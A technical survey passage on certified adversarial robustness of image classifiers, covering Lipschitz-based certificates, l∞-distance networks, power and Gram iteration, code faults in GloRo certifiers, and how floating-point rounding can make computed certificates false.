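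*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses the network's local Lipschitz constant to compute a larger smoothing radius. It estimates this constant, so the radius is only as reliable as the estimate.

### Changes limited per pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of the perturbation's l2 length. If each of d values may change by up to η, that length can reach η√d, so the usual l2 radii, 0.141 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on ImageNet, cover changes of only about 0.65/255 in every value.

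An l2 certificate on CIFAR-10 would need a radius of 1.74 to cover all changes of up to 8/255 per value, a common limit in work on adversarial training. Even a limit of 2/255 would require a radius of 0.43, slightly more than the largest of the usual test radii, 108/255 (about 0.42). Converting in the other direction loses just as much, since a certificate for 8/255 per value guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.03.

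Smoothing has this problem too. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier theoretical work showing that smoothing can't give useful per-pixel certificates beyond a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the input dimension.

### Networks built for the l∞ norm

For per-pixel limits, the natural choice is a network with a small Lipschitz constant L in the l∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. The certified radius is then the margin divided by 2L. A standard network keeps L at 1 by limiting the sum of the absolute weights in each row to 1 and using activations that act on each value separately. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that such networks can fail badly on very simple tasks.

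Consider the logical OR of d inputs, which is 0 if every input is 0 and 1 otherwise. Any two different strings of 0s and 1s are a distance of 1 apart in the l∞ norm, so a nearest-neighbour rule certifies a radius of 1/2. A standard network can't certify more than 1/(2d):

1. Start with every input at 0, and consider switching on each input by itself. In the first layer, switching on input i changes a unit by the size of its i-th weight. Over all i, these changes add up to at most 1.
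2. The activation can't enlarge the changes, and the next layer's weights also sum to at most 1. For every unit in every later layer, the total therefore stays at or below 1.
3. For the two logits together, the total is at most 2. For at least one input, the lead between the logits changes by no more than 2/d.
4. Class 0 must lead before this input is switched on, and class 1 must lead afterwards. The smaller of the two margins is therefore at most 1/d, and half of that is 1/(2d).

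With 784 inputs, the limit is 0.0006 instead of 0.5. The theorem covers every non-constant symmetric Boolean function, where "symmetric" means that the output depends only on how many inputs are 1. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so the result helps explain why standard l∞ networks do poorly even on that dataset.

Taking the maximum of the inputs avoids the problem, because switching on any input changes the maximum from 0 to 1. MinMax networks can compute the maximum by comparing pairs, but Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that these networks need depth proportional to d for some Boolean functions.

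Each unit in an l∞-distance net computes the largest |x_i − w_i| and adds a bias. Whatever the weights are, the unit's output can't change by more than the largest change in any single input. A single unit with all weights at zero computes OR, and two layers can represent any Boolean function.

SortNet generalises this unit by sorting the differences from largest to smallest and taking a weighted sum, with each weight ρ times the one before. If ρ is 0, only the largest difference counts and SortNet becomes an l∞-distance net. Sorting is slow, so training drops each difference with probability ρ and takes the largest that remains, which on average equals the weighted sum.

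The main alternative is interval-based training. It follows intervals through the network, as BCP does but without the Lipschitz ball, and trains the network to classify correctly even in the worst case within those intervals. The calculation is fast but loose. If two units both copy an input between −1 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but the calculated interval runs from −2 to 2. On a version of ImageNet, SortNet beat the best earlier certified result, which came from interval-based training, and trained 22 times faster.

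### Adversarial training

Adversarial training often gives higher accuracy under attack than certified training does. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Huang and colleagues was about six points more accurate under attack than their certified network, but their local bound certified none of the adversarially trained network's predictions.

Adversarial training aims to minimise the loss under the worst possible perturbation of each image, but an attack only approximates that perturbation. As Brau and colleagues explain, training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst loss, and a stronger attack may find a higher one. This means a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. Certified training instead minimises a loss that accounts for every perturbation within the radius. That loss also includes some effects that no perturbation can produce,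 which reduces accuracy.

### Margin certificates for other tasks

In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also use the margin to detect attacks that have already happened. A successful attack has to reverse the lead between two classes, so the margins before and after it add up to at most √2 Lε, where ε is the largest allowed perturbation. A detector that refuses every input with a margin of √2 Lε or less therefore catches every successful attack. Like a GloRo Net, it refuses exactly the inputs without a certificate at ε.

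Most pretrained classifiers have no useful global bound, so the detectors estimate a slope for each input from a perturbed copy. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they rejected every tested attack within the allowed size, and 62% to 82% of those attacks met the paper's condition for a formal guarantee. But the condition depends on the original image, which isn't available when the detector is in use. False alarms can also be frequent. At ε = 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of clean images, and 32.2% when the classifier had been adversarially trained. On a vision transformer at ε = 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6%.

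In segmentation, a network assigns a class to every pixel, and the usual certificate applies to each pixel separately. A Lipschitz bound L on all the logits together gives a stronger result, because it limits the total change across all pixels. To change the predicted class of a pixel with margin m, an attacker must move its logits by a squared distance of at least m²/2. Under a perturbation of size ε, these squared distances add up to at most (Lε)² over the whole image. If L and ε are both 1 and every margin is 0.5, no pixel can be certified individually, but an attacker can change the predicted class of at most eight pixels.

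Edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, is a natural measure of an attack on text. The definition of a certificate that Brau and colleagues use allows any distance between inputs, so it covers edit distance. If one edit can change one class's lead over another by at most 1, no two edits can overturn a lead of 2.5. Finding the limit for one edit requires different mathematics from the spectral norms used for images, because inserting a character shifts all the characters after it.

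## Can a computed certificate be wrong?

The certificate theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, but a program computes L from the weights and the margin from the network's output using rounded numbers. The program can issue a false certificate if it underestimates L, if its code has a bug, or if rounding changes the network's outputs by more than the certificate allows for.

### Stopping power iteration too early

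Because power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large.

Take a classifier with one linear layer and two classes, whose logits are 3 times the first coordinate and 2 times the second. The layer's spectral norm is 3. The input (2, 1) has logits 6 and 2, so the margin is 4 and the correct certificate is 4 / (√2 × 3), or 0.94. The nearest input with tied logits is 1.11 away. Suppose power iteration starts from the vector (0.28, 0.96), which points mostly in the wrong direction:

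| Rounds completed | Estimated norm | Claimed radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.10 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 2.93 | 0.97 |

The first two certificates are false. For example, the input (1, 1.65) is only 1.19 away and has logits 3 and 3.3, so the model predicts the second class. The last two radii happen to be safe, but the theorem doesn't justify them, because they are larger than 0.94.

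More rounds help, but no fixed number is enough for every starting vector. From (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 2 forever. The errors also multiply across layers, so if the estimate is 1% too low in each of 20 layers, the radius comes out 22% too large.

Tsuzuku and colleagues add an allowance to the estimate. Let R be the length of MᵀMu in the latest round, which approaches the squared norm. Let Δ be the increase in R since the previous round, multiplied by the number of inputs to the layer. The squared norm is then at most

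R + (Δ + √(Δ(4R + Δ))) / 2

with a probability of at least 1 − √(2/π), or about 20%, over the random choice of starting vector. In the example, R rises from 4.59 to 5.96 in the second round, so Δ is 2.74 and the bound on the norm is 3.41, safely above 3.

A bound that may be too low four times in five is useless by itself. But if the program runs power iteration from 128 random starts and keeps the largest bound, the result is too low only if all 128 bounds are, which has a probability below 10⁻¹². Every image shares the same L, so a single failure could affect all the certificates at once, whereas in randomised smoothing each image has its own small chance of a false certificate.

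### Bounding the norm from above

Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm from above, which is the safe direction for a certificate. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) repeatedly replace the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares all its singular values. They then take the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value. Finally, they take one square root for each round to undo the squaring.

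For a matrix with singular values 3 and 2, the Frobenius norm is √13, or 3.61. After one round the singular values are 9 and 4, the Frobenius norm is 9.85, and its square root is 3.14. The next two rounds give 3.014 and 3.0003. The claimed radius rises from 0.78 towards 0.94, so stopping early gives a smaller certificate that is still valid.

The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration converged to within the computer's precision in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. Each round takes more computation, however, because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. For convolutions, the method handles each frequency separately and therefore assumes circular padding. The entries grow so fast that the program has to rescale them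 in every round and undo the rescaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

### Mistakes in the code

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in the code that Leino and colleagues published for GloRo Nets.

The first is in power iteration, which should rescale its vector to length 1 in every round. The code adds 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing, to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are so small that the vector's length is far below 10⁻⁹, the division doesn't bring it back to 1. The vector shrinks from round to round, and so does the estimated norm.

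To exploit this, the team trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. These changes cancel because the layers are separated by a ReLU, so the network computes the same function. Yet the GloRo code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, where the best genuine figures are about 63%. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the digits the code had certified, so the true robust accuracy is at most about 13%.

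The second fault concerns ties. The extra "cannot certify" logit should account for every class except the predicted one, but the code also leaves out any class whose logit equals the highest. If all the logits are equal, no class remains, the extra logit becomes minus infinity, and the code certifies the prediction at any radius. Yet such an input lies on the decision boundary, where the smallest change can alter the prediction. The team found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST by searching for images that make every logit zero.

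The third fault comes from rounding. In a toy network with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, the code calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every output at every radius.

All three faults require unusual weights or a specially constructed input, so they matter most when someone else supplies the network or the images. They are not evidence that the published GloRo scores are wrong.

### A certifier with a proof

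Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. They proved that if the program certifies an output at radius ε, every input that produces this output keeps its predicted class under all perturbations up to ε. The program uses Gram iteration and exact fractions. It shortens long fractions to keep the calculation manageable, but adds a bound on the resulting error. It also rounds square roots up.

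The proof takes some standard mathematical facts as given, for example that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm. It covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network itself computes with exact real numbers, which no deployed network does.

On ordinary GloRo-trained networks, the verified certifier and the original code nearly agree. Certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 was 95.40%, only 0.01 points below the original code's figure. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 it was 35.95%, a difference of 0.22 points. So the faults and power iteration's underestimates had little effect here, though these networks are much smaller than the leading ones. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Each output then took about 8 milliseconds to certify.

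### Rounding inside the network

Rounding errors in either the certifier's calculation or the network's can make a certificate false. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, exploited rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside the certified radii of linear classifiers, and inside a radius that a well-known verifier had certified for a neural network. They proposed calculating with intervals that always round outwards. Using exact fractions also protects the certifier's calculation, but neither remedy changes the rounding in the network's own calculation.

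A network that runs on rounded numbers has no finite Lipschitz constant. When two inputs fall on different sides of a rounding step, their outputs differ by a fixed amount, however close the inputs are. However, Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, which might leave enough slack to cover the rounding error.

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that a computed certificate can be wrong when the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. For each of the three networks from the 2025 paper, Murray collected 30 pairs of inputs. In each pair, the verified certifier certified one input, but the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, classified the other differently even though it lay within the certified radius. These radii were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. In 16-bit arithmetic they reached 0.009.

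A search among ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates for these networks at the usual test radii. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in normally trained 32-bit networks are very small, and most certified images have margin to spare.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and a bias to the output layer that cancels its effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on biases. But near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so 1,000,000.3 becomes 1,000,000.3125. The output layer multiplies and adds many such numbers, and its bias cancels the effect of the added million but not the rounding errors.

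The altered network was 98.33% accurate, down from 98.40%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 digits at radius 0.3. For 24 of those digits, Murray found an ordinary image that was within the radius but that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates there). The 2025 proof doesn't cover networks with biases, but extending it to them would not prevent this attack.

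### The repaired bound

Murray's remedy keeps the exact network's Lipschitz constant and bounds the rounding errors separately. Let K be a bound on how fast the predicted class's lead over a rival can change, as in a GloRo Net. The argument goes from the computed lead at the original image to the computed lead at a perturbed one:

1. At the original image, the exact lead may be smaller than the computed one by at most E₁.
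2. Moving to any image within ε reduces the exact lead by at most Kε.
3. At the new image, the computed lead may be smaller than the exact one by at most E₂.

The prediction is therefore safe if the computed lead over every rival exceeds Kε + E₁ + E₂. In the earlier example with a lead of 2, K = 2.83 and ε = 0.5, Kε is 1.41, which leaves 0.59 for rounding.

The program calculates E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer can amplify the error it receives by a factor of roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number can grow too large for the format. To tighten the bounds, it can also run the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones.

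Murray tested six fully connected ReLU networks. Two of them recognise handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection, and one classifies particle-physics measurements from a dataset called HIGGS. The table gives certified accuracy for 32-bit networks:

| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring the network's rounding | Repaired bound | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
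| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 62.69% | 59.13% | 61.97% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |

The repaired certifier rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the usual radii on the networks with huge biases. The repair loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 images are on average 207 times as long as the radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST images. Network size doesn't explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10, since the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers.

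Murray also runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the norm computation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. The method's proofs are machine-checked, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program with no proof that it implements the method correctly. It reproduces the verified certifier's results on the three shared networks.

### What this means for the largest networks

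LipNeXt's certificates assume that L is 1. The correction after every epoch keeps the errors from truncating the exponential series tiny, but rounding may matter more. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about eight significant binary digits, so rounding can change a weight by up to 0.4%. They report no final check of L, and they don't say which precision they used to compute the certified accuracies.

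Small errors could compound over LipNeXt's depth. Each of its 32 blocks multiplies by three orthogonal matrices, so if every matrix had a norm of 1.001, the product bound would be 1.10 and the provable radii would be 9% smaller. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy falls by 14.4 points between radii of 36/255 and 72/255. At that rate, a 10% error in L would lower certified accuracy at 36/255 by about 1.4 points, roughly half of LipNeXt's lead over BRONet. The actual error may be much smaller.

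Checking the finished matrices would be practical. Computing safe bounds for all the square matrices in the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt would take roughly a day on a laptop, extrapolating from Murray's timings.

Errors from rounding while the network runs are harder to rule out. In 16-bit arithmetic, Murray's method certified no inputs, even with a format more precise than bfloat16. This doesn't show that 16-bit certificates are false. Graphics processors often multiply 16-bit numbers but add the results in 32 bits, which the method doesn't yet cover.

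In 32-bit arithmetic, the allowance for rounding would probably be much larger for LipNeXt than for Murray's networks. On HIGGS, accounting for rounding lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.4 points when the network was 128 units wide and by 5.9 points when it was 1,024 units wide, and LipNeXt has up to 5,792 channels. A 224 × 224 photograph also has seven times the ℓ2 norm of a CIFAR-10 image of similar brightness. In 64-bit arithmetic, none of Murray's networks lost any certificates when rounding was accounted for, but those certificates hold only if the deployed network also runs in 64-bit arithmetic.
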